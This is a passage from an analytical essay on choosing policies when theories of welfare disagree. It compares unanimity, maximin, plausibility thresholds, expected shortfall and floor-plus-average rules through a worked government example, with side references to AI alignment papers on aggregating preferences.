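Amartya Sen's answer, the intersection approach, is to accept only the judgements that hold under all possible weights. Someone who has more of every relevant thing is better off, and this is "decidable without waiting to get agreement on the relative weights". Sen thought this approach could take us "quite a distance", though he didn't expect it to rank everyone. Foster and colleagues apply the same idea when they test rankings under all weights.

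Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, prove that the intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences, even though the approach seems as uncontroversial as a principle could be. The Pareto principle in this debate concerns people rather than candidates. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome. The example below also assumes that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them.

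### Having more and being better off

A small example shows how the conflict arises. Person 1 values h units of health and m units of money at h + 3m, so money matters more to them. Person 2 values the same amounts at 3h + m, so health matters more to them. Both always want more of each. The example has four outcomes, written with health before money.

| Outcome | Person 1 has | Person 2 has | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
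|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 4) | (6, 2) | 20 | 20 |
| B | (7.5, 3.5) | (6.5, 2.5) | 18 | 22 |
| C | (1.5, 5.5) | (4.5, 8.5) | 18 | 22 |
| D | (2, 6) | (4, 8) | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a transfer from someone with more of both goods to someone with less of both is an improvement, provided the giver still has more of both afterwards. In outcome A, person 1 has more health and more money than person 2. Transferring 0.5 of each to person 2 gives outcome B, so B is better than A.

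Both people are indifferent between B and C. Person 1 loses 6 units of health but gains 2 of money, which they value three times as much as health. Person 2 loses 2 units of health and gains 6 of money. By the Pareto principle, C is as good as B.

In outcome C, person 2 has more of both goods. Transferring 0.5 of each to person 1 leads to outcome D, so D is better than C. Both people are indifferent between D and A, so A is as good as D. But C is as good as B, and B is better than A. It follows that A is better than itself, which is impossible.

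The last two columns show that both people were doing equally well in outcome A by their own standards. The first transfer took 2 units of value from person 1 and gave them to person 2, and the second reversed this. The principle still counted both transfers as progress because it is based only on who has more goods. The example doesn't assume that anyone can turn health into money. It only compares outcomes, which a consistent ranking must be able to do.

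Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, proves that the conflict remains even without the preference for equality behind the transfers, which assumes that helping the person with less is an improvement. With the same numbers, person 1 at (8, 4) has more than person 2 at (6, 2), so person 1 is better off. Person 2 is just as well off at (4, 8) as at (6, 2), and at (4, 8) they have more than person 1 would have at (2, 6). But person 1 is just as well off at (2, 6) as at (8, 4). Without any transfer, it follows that person 1 is better off at (8, 4) than at (8, 4), which is a contradiction.

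Fleurbaey explains that someone can have a lot of everything but in the wrong proportions. At (8, 4), person 1 has plenty of health, which they value less, and relatively little money. The conflict remains if we compare people's sets of options instead of what they have, because people can also care about the mix of options.

This qualifies the findings about country rankings. When one country scores higher on every indicator, it ranks higher under any weights that apply to both countries, but it may not if each country is judged by its own people's priorities. A single set of weights always puts (8, 4) above (6, 2), although person 1 and person 2 are equally well off by their own standards. A dashboard can show that a person is better off when they have more of everything, whatever weights they use, but it can't always show which of two people with different priorities is worse off.

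### Fleurbaey's way out

Fleurbaey keeps the Pareto principle but applies the idea that having more means being better off only within a "thin" set of bundles, where one of any two bundles contains at least as much of everything as the other. An example is the set of all bundles proportional to some reference bundle, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). To compare two people, we find the multiple of the reference bundle that each considers as good as what they have. The person with the higher multiple is better off.

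If the reference bundle is (1, 1), person 1 values it at 1 + 3 = 4 and person 2 at 3 + 1 = 4. In outcomes A and D, each person has a value of 20, equivalent to five reference bundles, so they are equally well off. In outcomes B and C, person 1 has the equivalent of 4.5 bundles and person 2 the equivalent of 5.5. The transfer from A to B now counts as reducing equality and the transfer from C to D as increasing it, so there is no cycle.

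This method needs only each person's ranking of bundles, although somebody has to choose the reference bundle. If we doubled all of person 1's values, the value of the reference bundle would double too, so the multiples would stay the same.

| Reference bundle | Persons 1 and 2 in A and D | Persons 1 and 2 in B and C | Transfer that reduces inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 and 5 | 4.5 and 5.5 | C to D |
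| (2, 1) | 4 and 2.86 | 3.6 and 3.14 | A to B |
| (1, 2) | 2.86 and 4 | 2.57 and 4.4 | C to D |

Person 1 is better off in all four outcomes if the reference is (2, 1), and person 2 is better off in all four if it is (1, 2). Both rankings are consistent. The choice of reference plays the same role here as normalization does for rival readings of welfare. Fleurbaey thinks fairness can guide this choice. For instance, if people have a claim to an equal share of resources, it seems relevant whether each of them prefers what they have to that share.

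Fleurbaey advised the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP on its headline indicators, and the broader of the two options the group describes resembles this method. Suppose someone in poor health earns $30,000 and would give up $6,000 of it to be well. By their own judgement, they are as well off as a healthy person with the same preferences who earns $24,000. Good health is the reference, and the remaining income measures how well off they are. Researchers already have estimates of what people would give up for higher life expectancy, but according to the group, they have yet to work out such figures for some of the other dimensions.

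## How the choice of candidates decides the result

Somebody has to write the list of candidates before unanimity or maximin can be applied, just as somebody has to choose the indicators for a dashboard. The four readings in the government example come from standard theories of well-being, but an adviser could add a fifth, split one into two versions, or argue that one doesn't belong.

### A fifth candidate

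Suppose the adviser thinks that people live better when they manage their own affairs, and proposes self-reliance as a fifth candidate. Schooling increases self-reliance, clinics reduce it a little because people come to depend on doctors, and the mood drug reduces it a lot.

| Option | Self-reliance | Lowest of four scores | Lowest of five | Average of four | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
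| Present state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mood drug | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Clinics | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Schooling | 6 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 7.725 | 7.38 |

The unanimity rule already forbade the drug and schooling. It now forbids the clinics too, so the government can't change anything. Maximin also keeps the present state, while the average still picks schooling.

Under the unanimity rule, each new candidate adds a condition that a change has to meet, so a change that lowered some score before will still fail. The set of permitted changes can therefore only shrink, with one small exception. If a change leaves all the existing scores exactly level, it wasn't an improvement before, but it becomes one if the new candidate scores it higher. For maximin,

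min{u₁(x), …, uₙ(x), uₙ₊₁(x)} ≤ min{u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)},

so a new candidate never raises an option's value. It can still move an option up the ranking by lowering its rivals, as happened to the present state. A soft minimum with a sharpness of 2 picked the clinics when there were four candidates. With five it picks schooling, at 5.65 against 5 for the present state and 4.77 for the clinics.

Someone who wants a particular result can look for a reading that delivers it. Under the unanimity rule, one candidate that scores a proposal below the baseline is enough to block it. Maximin will choose the drug if one added candidate scores the drug at 2 or more and everything else below 2. With so few candidates, an average isn't much safer, since a fifth reading that scored the drug 10 and schooling 5 would put the drug ahead by 36 points to 35.9. But if the list already has 100 candidates, each scoring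 from 0 to 10, adding one can move an equal-weight average by only about 0.1, though it can still decide the minimum.

### Counting a reading twice

Listing the same reading twice can change which option has the highest average, a weakness that the minimum lacks. Suppose the government goes back to its original four readings but lists pleasure twice, the second time as "enjoyment". The drug's total rises from 26 to 36 and schooling's from 30.9 to 35.8, so the drug now has the highest equal-weight total. The copy doesn't change the lowest scores or any results of the unanimity rule, but it changes the soft minimum, which contains an average. At a sharpness of 1, schooling's score falls from 6.21 to 5.78 and the choice switches to the clinics.

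Exact copies are easy to remove, but it is harder to say whether Mill's hedonism and Bentham's are two readings or one. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) studies this problem for AI benchmarks, where several similar tests can give a model too much credit for one skill. It proposes choosing a measure of how far apart the tests are and making tests that are close together share weight. In the government's case, pleasure and enjoyment would get one eighth of the weight each, and schooling would win again.

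Sharing weight fairly among similar theories is difficult. Suppose a list contains one objective-list theory and three very similar versions of hedonism. If the three versions are equally far from each other, it seems right to give half the weight to the objective-list theory and a sixth to each version. If two of them are nearly identical and the third is slightly different, the third should get a quarter and the other two an eighth each. As all three versions become more alike, the two cases become almost indistinguishable, but their weights still differ. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that full sharing among copies conflicts with treating near-copies almost equally. They keep the second requirement and weaken the first, requiring only that a new copy leave the weights of distant items nearly unchanged.

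The method lets users choose how to measure the distance between candidates. For readings of welfare, an obvious measure is how differently two candidates score known outcomes. But by that measure, mood and life satisfaction would look nearly identical until their scores diverged.

Duplication can also affect what a system learns about a single candidate. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) looks for ways to train reward models from human comparisons so that adding an answer very similar to an existing one doesn't change the learned reward much.

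### When every option has a defender

A very long list of candidates makes the Pareto rule useless, as a theorem about AI agents shows. AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans by averaging over every environment a computer program could simulate. One argument in its favour was that it is Pareto optimal across all these environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense, including one that does nothing.

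The proof starts with any policy π and assumes that a rival policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some sequence of events. The proof uses an environment that starts with this sequence. If the agent next does what π would do, it gets the highest reward forever, and if it does anything else, it gets nothing forever. The rival does worse than π here, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Each one stores only a finite sequence and one action, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

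The same construction works for readings of welfare. For each available option a, define a candidate

vₐ(x) = 10 if x = a, and 0 otherwise.

If the list contains such a buddy for every option, every option is a Pareto optimum, because moving away from any option a loses 10 points on vₐ. Maximin can't choose between the options either, because each has a lowest score of 0. The baseline's buddy alone is enough for the unanimity rule to forbid every change.

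An equal-weight average still ranks the four options in the same order, since each gains 10 points from its own buddy and nothing from the others. This holds only because the weights are equal. Leike and Hutter also show that for any policy a computer can follow, some choice of weights on the environments makes that policy almost the best. They give a very high weight to an environment that punishes any departure from the policy.

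The unanimity rule can be paralysed even by candidates much more reasonable than the buddies, which one can dismiss as absurd because nobody believes that schooling is the whole of human welfare. In the example, pleasure and self-reliance are enough, because pleasure rules out schooling and self-reliance rules out the drug and the clinics. Plenty of people hold something like the view that people do best in the conditions they are used to, and that reading alone would come close to being the buddy of the present state.

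### People who want others to suffer

Thomas Cederborg makes a related argument about people in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. It concerns proposals for a powerful AI that does what a large group wants, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In a later version, a delegate for each person negotiates over what the AI should do, on the assumption that if the delegates fail to agree, a vote drawn at random will decide.

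This gives an advantage to anyone who wants to hurt others, and the advantage grows with the harm they want to do. Suppose there are 100 delegates, and Bill's delegate would vote for an outcome that leaves everybody else 1,000 points worse off. The threat lowers each of the others' expected score by 10 points, so they do better to accept any demand that lowers it by less. If Bill's favourite outcome left them only 10 points worse off, they would accept a loss of at most 0.1 points.

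The delegates could be limited to Pareto improvements so that nobody can threaten anyone, but Cederborg argues that this would leave them with no options to consider. In a group of billions, whatever a powerful AI does will be worse for somebody, even if it does nothing.

One reply is that people with hostile wishes still accept trades. Suppose nine people want only cake, and a tenth also wants cake but counts every slice the others get as a loss. If he gets eleven slices and the others get one each, he is still two slices ahead, so everybody gains. This reply fails if he thinks an AI that leaves sinners unpunished is worse than no AI, however much cake it provides. One such person and one sinner who refuses to be punished are enough to block every proposal. Another reply is to ignore wishes about other people's suffering, but people can also make incompatible demands without malice. Two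 believers might each insist that an acceptable AI must rebuild a temple from the same ancient stones, but disagree about which temple.

These replies suggest that the outcome depends on how absolute people's demands are. If everyone would compromise in return for enough, a large enough gain can usually secure a unanimous agreement, although those who are hardest to satisfy will get the most. If even a few people wouldn't compromise for any amount, more resources won't help.

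Cederborg's argument is about persons, and he says it would be surprising to find a moral theory that wanted to harm a rival theory. Similarly, a reading of welfare doesn't count a low score on another reading as a gain. Two readings can still conflict, as when one values self-reliance and another values being looked after. With most readings, though, a loss can be offset. Adding a grant for small businesses that raised self-reliance by 2 points would make the clinics a gain on every reading again. If a reading puts one good above any amount of the others, no amount of those others could offset a loss of that good, so admitting such a reading is a much bigger decision than admitting self-reliance. A reading that counts every fulfilled desire can also bring in hostility between people, because it scores the punishment of sinners as a gain for those who want it.

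Another of Cederborg's examples shows that scaling can give an extreme candidate control of an average. Suppose an AI rescales everyone's preferences to have the same standard deviation and adds them up. Bob wants one outcome and regards all the others as equally bad, so he is that outcome's buddy. With a million possible outcomes, Bob's favourite is about 1,000 standard deviations above the rest. For someone whose scores are spread evenly from worst to best, the whole range is about 3.5 standard deviations, so Bob could outvote more than 280 such people. His power grows with the number of outcomes. With the government's four options, a buddy's gap would be only 2.3 standard deviations, so this scaling can seem harmless until a system starts to design its own options.

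### A reading nobody listed

Leaving out a reading can be worse than including a bad one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system that maximizes a function of some variables and ignores others "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of these variables, the result may be very bad.

Maximizing happiness alone left no beauty in Neth's example, and a worst-case rule can cause similar harm. Suppose the government can choose the size s of its clinic programme, from 0 to 5. Each unit raises each of the original four scores by 1 point and lowers the self-reliance score by 1 point.

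| Rule | Size chosen | Each of the original four | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin without self-reliance | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Average of all five | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Soft minimum of all five, k = 1 | 0.69 | 5.69 | 4.31 |
| Maximin of all five | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin doesn't protect a reading that isn't on the list. Demski raised the same worry about averages, that the candidates might not include the true reading. Adding self-reliance to the list protects it under maximin but not under an equal-weight average, because the other four readings outweigh it at every step.

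According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Russell's claim is likely to hold when a system pushes some variable to an unusual value, but this is less obvious when the variables only have to reach plausible values. If the government stopped as soon as the four listed scores reached 6, self-reliance would fall only to 4. An unlisted reading is therefore most at risk when the government can move the listed scores a long way.

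### Too many readings to check

Listing every reading anybody can think of would risk paralysis, and the list would soon become too long to go through. Each theory leaves questions open, such as whether better pleasures count for more or whether only well-informed desires matter. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions produce 2²⁰ readings, more than a million, and forty produce more than a trillion.

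A planner doesn't always have to score every reading separately. If each answer adds a separate amount to the score, choosing the less favourable answer to each question gives the lowest total, so twenty comparisons replace a million totals. Planning programs already use similar shortcuts to search huge numbers of possible plans. The shortcut doesn't work if the answers interact. Even when it works, the reading with the lowest total may be one that nobody holds, because it combines the less favourable answers to all the questions.

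Sampling is a good way to estimate an average but a poor way to find a minimum. Suppose one reading in a thousand scores an option 0 and the rest score it 6. The true average is 5.994, and a random sample of 100 readings will nearly always come within 0.1 of it. But the sample has only a 9.5% chance of including a reading that scores 0, and without one the lowest score will appear to be 6. The lava robot's designers faced a version of this problem because the robot took its worst case over a sample of reward functions.

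### A plausibility threshold

If the list must be neither too short nor too long, it needs a test for admission. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed one in 1982 for rival estimates of probability. As Weirich describes it in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, the decision maker starts with every estimate that the information doesn't rule out and ranks them by how much good evidence supports each. The decision maker then drops those below a threshold and applies maximin to the rest.

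Suppose the government applies this method to welfare and gives objective goods a probability of 0.30, fulfilled desires 0.25, life satisfaction 0.22, pleasure 0.18 and self-reliance 0.05.

| Threshold | Readings admitted | Changes the unanimity rule permits | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | all five | none | Present state |
| 0.10 | all but self-reliance | Clinics | Clinics |
| 0.20 | objective goods, desires, satisfaction | Clinics, schooling | Schooling |

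As Weirich explains, a higher threshold brings a greater risk of excluding the correct estimate. Oddly, the method lets people decide how much of this risk to take but makes them as cautious as possible about the estimates that remain. A reading can block a proposal if its probability is just above the threshold, but has no influence if its probability is just below. If the threshold is 0.05, a tiny revision that moves the probability of self-reliance across it can decide whether anyone gets a clinic.

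The threshold also brings back the problem of copies. If the government divides hedonism into Bentham's version and Mill's, with a probability of 0.09 each, both fall below a threshold of 0.10, and the rule picks schooling even if both versions score it at 4.9. Merging readings can have the same effect. If the government combines pleasure and life satisfaction into one reading, weighted by their probabilities, schooling scores 6.6 on it and again beats the clinics. Weirich points out that maximin has this problem in general and gives consistent advice only if one divides the possibilities so finely that further division makes no difference. Nobody knows how fine that division would have to be for theories of welfare.

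Weirich would replace maximin with a rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that has the highest expected value on some admitted estimate. For the government, this would permit the drug and schooling but not the clinics, which don't come first under any weights. Adding candidates can make Good's rule permit more options but never fewer. The result still depends on the list, but the danger here is that a single odd reading will make the rule permit something terrible.

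### More readings for higher stakes

A fixed threshold applies the same caution to a village trial and to a national programme. The economist and philosopher Brian Hill suggests adjusting it. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, starts with a series of nested sets of probability estimates. The smallest set contains only the best-supported estimates, and each larger set adds less certain ones. A function D, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a larger set to a decision with higher stakes. In the maximin version, an option f is worth

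min over p in D(f) of E_p[u(f)],

where E_p is again the expected value under p. The unanimity version applies Bewley's rule to the set assigned to the choice.

Suppose an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, and Ann and Bob can each bet on drawing a black ball for a $1 billion prize. They hold the same beliefs with the same confidence. With so much at stake, Ann considers every probability from 0 to 1, while Bob considers only those from 0.25 to 0.75. Under the worst-case rule, if each dollar counts equally, the bet is worth nothing to Ann and $250 million to Bob. For a $1 prize, Ann might use Bob's range too.

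Hill argues that this method separates a person's evidence from their attitude to uncertainty, which an ordinary set of estimates mixes up. If we know only that Bob uses a narrow range, we can't tell whether he has better evidence or minds uncertainty less. With Hill's method, experts can supply the nested sets and politicians can decide how cautious to be, which is a value judgement.

A government could apply the method to readings of welfare instead of probability estimates. A trial of the schooling programme in one town might have to satisfy only the three most probable readings, while a national programme would have to satisfy the original four and an irreversible reform all five. The government could test schooling now and build clinics across the country, but it would need to satisfy the self-reliance reading before doing anything permanent. This seems a sensible way to limit the influence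 of a dubious reading without ignoring it.

The method is harder to apply here than to probabilities, because the size of the stakes depends on the reading. The schooling programme makes a minor difference of 0.1 to the score if welfare is pleasure, and a major difference of 4 if welfare is fulfilled desires. The government could measure the stakes by the largest change on any reading, but it would then have to consult the readings it was trying to leave out. There is also no obvious group of experts to rank the readings, since philosophers' confidence in a theory of welfare partly reflects their own values. A government could also avoid scrutiny by introducing a national programme one town at a time, so that each decision had smaller stakes.

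### Discounting the lowest scores

The remaining approach admits a long list but gives the lowest score less influence, for example by dropping it and using the second lowest. With five candidates, the second-lowest score is 6 for both the clinics and schooling, 5 for the present state and 2 for the drug. Dropping one score assumes that at most one candidate is badly mistaken, and the method fails if a candidate is duplicated. If pleasure is on the list twice, schooling's second-lowest score falls to 4.9 and the clinics win. The rule can also drop a score that correctly reflects harm. On the original four readings, the drug's second-lowest score is 5, the same as the present state's, because the rule ignores the damage to friendship and learning.

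Averaging the lowest few scores keeps some of that warning. The two lowest of the five scores average 5.45 for schooling, 5 for the clinics and for the present state, and 1.5 for the drug. Copies still affect the result because they take up places among the lowest two.

Using probabilities avoids this. The government can choose a share of the total probability, such as 20%, and average each option's scores over the least favourable readings that make up that share. Banks use the same calculation, called expected shortfall, to measure how bad their worst losses could be. For the clinics, the worst 20% consists of self-reliance, with a probability of 0.05, and a further 0.15 from the other readings. The result is (0.05 × 4 + 0.15 × 6) / 0.20 = 5.5.

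| Share of probability | Present state | Mood drug | Clinics | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Worst 20% | 5 | 1.75 | 5.5 | 5.01 |
| Worst 50% | 5 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.78 |
| All (weighted average) | 5 | 5.68 | 5.9 | 7.89 |

The government keeps the present state if the share is below 10%, builds clinics if it is between 10% and about 28%, and expands schooling if it is higher. Dividing hedonism into two versions with the same scores doesn't change the choice, because the two versions split its probability between them. An improbable reading has a small effect instead of a veto, and no reading gains or loses all its influence at a threshold.

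This way of admitting candidates handles copies and improbable readings better than the others. But it requires a probability for every reading and a common scale for their scores, both of which the unanimity rule was meant to avoid. It also requires choosing a share, and in the example a different option wins at 5%, 20% and 50%.

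## Whether cautious rules settle for the least that all candidates share

Cautious rules require support from every reading of welfare, so they tend to favour goods that matter on all of them, such as health and relief from pain. They tend to neglect goods that matter a lot on one reading and little on the others, such as great achievements, deep knowledge or intense joy. Critics can fairly ask whether such rules settle for the least that all the readings share, even when the list of readings is well chosen.

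In the government's case, clinics score 1.1 points higher than schooling on pleasure, but 2 points lower on life satisfaction and 3 points lower on both fulfilled desires and objective goods. Choosing clinics therefore loses about 7 points for every point gained. If the other three readings share the remaining weight equally, clinics have the higher weighted average only when pleasure gets more than 71% of the weight.

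Someone who objects to this may mean that the readings share too little to guide a policy, that cautious rules lose the best outcomes, or that these rules make different ways of living alike. These complaints need separate answers. A long list of shared goods would show that the readings have much in common, but the government would still lose the 8 points.

### When a shared good wins

The unanimity rule permits a good that raises welfare on only one reading, as long as it doesn't lower welfare on another. For example, it permits a concert hall that adds only to pleasure, unless the taxes that pay for it lower the score on another reading.

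Maximin sometimes favours such goods too. Suppose the four scores start level and the government has a budget to spend. Each unit of money spent on health raises every score by 1. The government can also buy four special goods, each of which raises the score on one reading only, by r₁, r₂, r₃ or r₄ per unit of money. Raising every score by 1 point costs 1 unit through health and

1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃ + 1/r₄

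through the special goods. Maximin picks the cheaper method. If the rates are 10, 5, 5 and 5, the special goods cost 0.7 units, so maximin buys all four and no extra health care. If the rates are 10, 2, 2 and 2, they cost 1.6 units, so the whole budget goes to health.

With a budget of 4, the second government raises every score by 4. Maximizing an equal-weight average would instead mean spending everything on the first special good, which raises one score by 40 and leaves the others unchanged. So when the special goods on the other readings are expensive, maximin can pass over an intense joy that is cheap to produce.

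### How much the theories share

Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, argues that rival theories have a lot in common once we stop asking what well-being consists of. Taylor calls something a marker of well-being if every mainstream theory treats it as a part, a reliable cause or a reliable sign of well-being. Health, for example, is a part of well-being on many objective lists. A hedonist can care about it because illness hurts, and a desire theorist because illness interferes with what people want.

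Taylor counts five mainstream theories: the four in the government's example and the neo-Aristotelian view that people do well by developing and using their human capacities. The provisional list has nine markers: happiness, health, life satisfaction, success in one's central goals, supportive relationships, personal development, leisure, adequate income and rewarding employment. The last two aren't parts of well-being on any of the five theories, but they help people get the rest.

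This list is broad enough that a government could use it to justify schools as well as clinics, since personal development includes knowledge, courage and aesthetic appreciation. But the agreement behind it is weaker than the unanimity rule requires. A marker only has to go with well-being most of the time and other things being equal, whereas the unanimity rule covers all the effects of a particular change. Schooling, for example, promotes personal development but lowers pleasure by 0.1. Happiness is also a marker, and the list includes no method for weighing one marker against another.

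Taylor accepts that a list like this describes well-being in less detail than a single theory, because it doesn't separate the parts of well-being from its causes and signs, but thinks broad acceptance justifies the loss of detail. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory* that the evidence for well-being policy is already deficient because it lacks theory.

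Goodhart's law applies to markers too. Taylor imagines that frequent smiling is a sign of well-being but not a cause. A survey could then usefully count smiles, but a drug that stimulated the facial nerves would not improve anyone's well-being. The philosopher Gil Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, sees this as a problem with counting mere signs of well-being as markers.

### Ordinary policies and unusual ones

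Governments may need less agreement than philosophers do. Hersch points out in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* that governments leave much of private life alone, so they don't have to settle every case on which theories of welfare disagree. For example, if someone wants to buy their spouse a birthday present but choosing one makes them anxious, buying it may leave them better off on a desire theory and worse off on a mental-state theory.

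Policies also deal with whole populations, so rare cases hardly matter. Amartya Sen distinguished an affluent person who fasts from a poor one who starves, but nearly everyone who suffers from malnutrition is starving rather than fasting. Legislators don't have to plan for hypothetical cases like Nozick's experience machine.

The theories still favor different policies in some cases. Hersch gives the example of national parks, which may seem a waste of money on a desire theory if most people don't want to spend time outdoors, but a good investment on an objective-list theory. The Happier Lives Institute calls current knowledge of how far the theories' priorities differ "far from complete". To find out, researchers would first need a valid measure of well-being for each theory.

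People who measure well-being in the same way can still disagree about the value of saving lives, even though it seems the clearest shared good. *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022) compares a charity that supplies anti-malarial bednets with one that treats depression, under different assumptions about how bad it is to die at a given age and which point on a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale marks a life with no well-being overall. The nets came out ahead only if death is as bad as the loss of all the well-being a person would have had, and the neutral point is below 1. The Happier Lives Institute, which published the paper, has since updated many of its estimates, including the one for the depression charity, so the ranking may have changed. But better data wouldn't remove the dependence on these two assumptions, because they are philosophical.

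Hersch's reasons for expecting agreement are weakest in the unfamiliar situations for which Armstrong proposed a conservative mix. The mood drug is a mild version of the experience machine. A powerful AI system might also tailor its actions to each person and affect parts of life that governments leave alone.

### Compromises that are nobody's favourite

Hersch's own proposal is an example of keeping only the common core of the theories. Amy likes basketball, Ben likes tennis and Casey likes relay racing. Amy mainly wants a ball, Ben wants no physical contact and Casey wants teams, so they agree to watch volleyball. Similarly, Hersch takes one requirement from each family of theories: well-being must be something a person experiences, something they endorse and something that really happens. On this view, well-being consists of "endorsed veridical experiences".

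This account leaves out a good deal. If a scientist's work leads to a cure but the scientist never hears of it, then on this account the achievement adds nothing to their well-being. Hersch finds this reasonable, though many defenders of objective lists would not. Hersch presents the account only as useful for choosing policies, not as true.

Maximin doesn't shrink welfare in this way. Someone might have many pleasures they don't approve of and many achievements they never learn about. Their life scores well on hedonism and on an objective list of achievements, so the lower of the two scores is high. On Hersch's account, neither the pleasures nor the achievements count. A worst-case rule applies each reading in full and requires only that no score be low, so a life can satisfy different readings through entirely different goods.

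### Whether good enough is good enough

Armstrong defends settling for less than the best in *Very different, very adequate outcomes*. An AI maximizes

U = q × Uₚ + (1 − q) × Uₕ,

where Uₚ measures how far people's preferences are satisfied and Uₕ measures their pleasure. With q at 5%, people are generally happy and get what they prefer unless it would make them unhappy. With q at 95%, they get anything they prefer that doesn't cause enormous misery. These futures are very different, but Armstrong considers both acceptable, and says few people would risk the survival of the universe to move q within that range. The danger lies at the extremes. At 0 people's preferences count for nothing, and at 1 people might be permanently miserable.

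A commenter objected that the difference could be enormous. Suppose Uₚ is the correct measure, and lowering q from 100% to 5% halves it. By expected value, that loss is as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. Armstrong replied that no value of q is the true one, because human preferences are vague and partly contradictory. People also seem to mind a loss much more than they welcome an equal gain. On this view, the important thing is that every preference has some positive influence on the future. Armstrong acknowledged that a smooth minimum might be better than a weighted sum.

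As in Armstrong's dispute with Demski, the answer depends largely on how quickly returns diminish. The faster they diminish, the less is lost by choosing a good outcome under a cautious rule instead of the best one.

Armstrong's claim also depends on which readings are included. If the government weighs only fulfilled desires and pleasure, it chooses the drug when it gives desires a weight below 56%, and schooling otherwise. Neither option is a disaster on those two readings, since the drug scores 5 for desires and 10 for pleasure, and schooling scores 9 and 4.9. But the drug scores only 2 for objective goods, which the government left out.

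### Strict rules for permanent changes

A secure floor is worth more when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose objective goods are what matters and the drug lowers them by 3 points a year. If the government notices after a year that friendships are declining and withdraws the drug, the total loss is 3 points. If the drug causes permanent dependence, the loss over fifty years is 150 points.

The government could therefore apply the unanimity rule only to large or irreversible changes and use the average for everything else. The addictive drug would fail the unanimity rule, while schooling could go ahead because the government could cancel the programme. This is close to Hill's idea of consulting more readings when the stakes are higher, if permanence counts as part of the stakes.

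However, it isn't always clear which changes are reversible. The government can close a school, but the former pupils won't go back to wanting what they wanted before. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions may shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives. People who answer a satisfaction survey after the programme might therefore apply standards that the programme had raised.

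Refusing to act can also cause permanent losses. A child who misses ten years of school because the government is waiting for agreement doesn't get those years back. A rule that applies its strictest test only to new measures won't count such losses unless the baseline includes them.

### A floor with an average above it

Another compromise is to require every score to reach a floor and then choose the option with the highest average among those that do.

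| Floor for every score | Choice | Choice if schooling isn't available |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Schooling | Mood drug |
| Above 2, up to 4.9 | Schooling | Clinics |
| Above 4.9, up to 6 | Clinics | Clinics |
| Above 6 | none | none |

A floor of 5 on every reading works like the unanimity rule but also chooses among the permitted options. A floor of 3 or 4 excludes the drug but not schooling, which seems close to what most people would want from a cautious rule. The floors, like a tolerance for small losses, don't need a common scale, but the average above them does.

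A fixed floor gives great importance to tiny differences around it. The government can soften it by subtracting a penalty from the average, equal to c times the total number of points by which scores fall short of 5:

- schooling gets 7.725 − 0.1c
- clinics get 6
- the drug gets 6.5 − 3c

Schooling ranks first, clinics second and the drug third for any c between about 0.17 and 17, so the government can rank the three options even if it is very unsure how cautious to be. This is a version of Armstrong's advice to build the caution into the average.

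The range is so wide because schooling's loss is tiny and the drug's is large. If schooling lowered pleasure to 3, the same ranking would hold only for c between 0.17 and about 0.63, and the government would have to choose the penalty much more carefully.

### Different ways of living

Maximin, which ranks each life by its lowest score, would push everybody towards the same balanced life. A genius tormented by her work might score 10 for objective goods and 2 for pleasure. Maximin would rank her life below a placid one that scored 3 on both.

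Maximin need not settle for the least that all readings share if the population's scores are first averaged on each reading. If half the people score 10 for pleasure and 3 for objective goods, and the other half score the reverse, both averages are 6.5. Maximin then ranks this population above one in which everybody scores 6 on both. But averages can hide a person who is badly off on every reading, as in Decancq's example of two countries.

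Governments can also provide the shared goods and leave the rest to each person. Suppose a quarter of the population accepts each of the four readings, and each person chooses between the drug and schooling. Those who care about pleasure or life satisfaction take the drug, and the others choose schooling. Judged by their own readings, the four groups score 10, 9, 9 and 9, an average of 9.25, compared with 7.725 if everyone has schooling. The gain of 1.525 equals Armstrong's measure of splintering.

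But the readings are rival accounts of what is good for everybody, so some of these people may be wrong about their own welfare. The table shows the population's average score if one reading is correct for everyone.

| Correct reading | Everyone gets clinics | Everyone gets schooling | Each person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6 | 4.9 | 7.45 |
| Life satisfaction | 6 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Fulfilled desires | 6 | 9 | 7 |
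| Objective goods | 6 | 9 | 5.5 |

Individual choice spreads the risk. Its lowest score is 5.5, higher than schooling's 4.9 and not much below the clinics' 6. Its average of about 7.1 is well above theirs.

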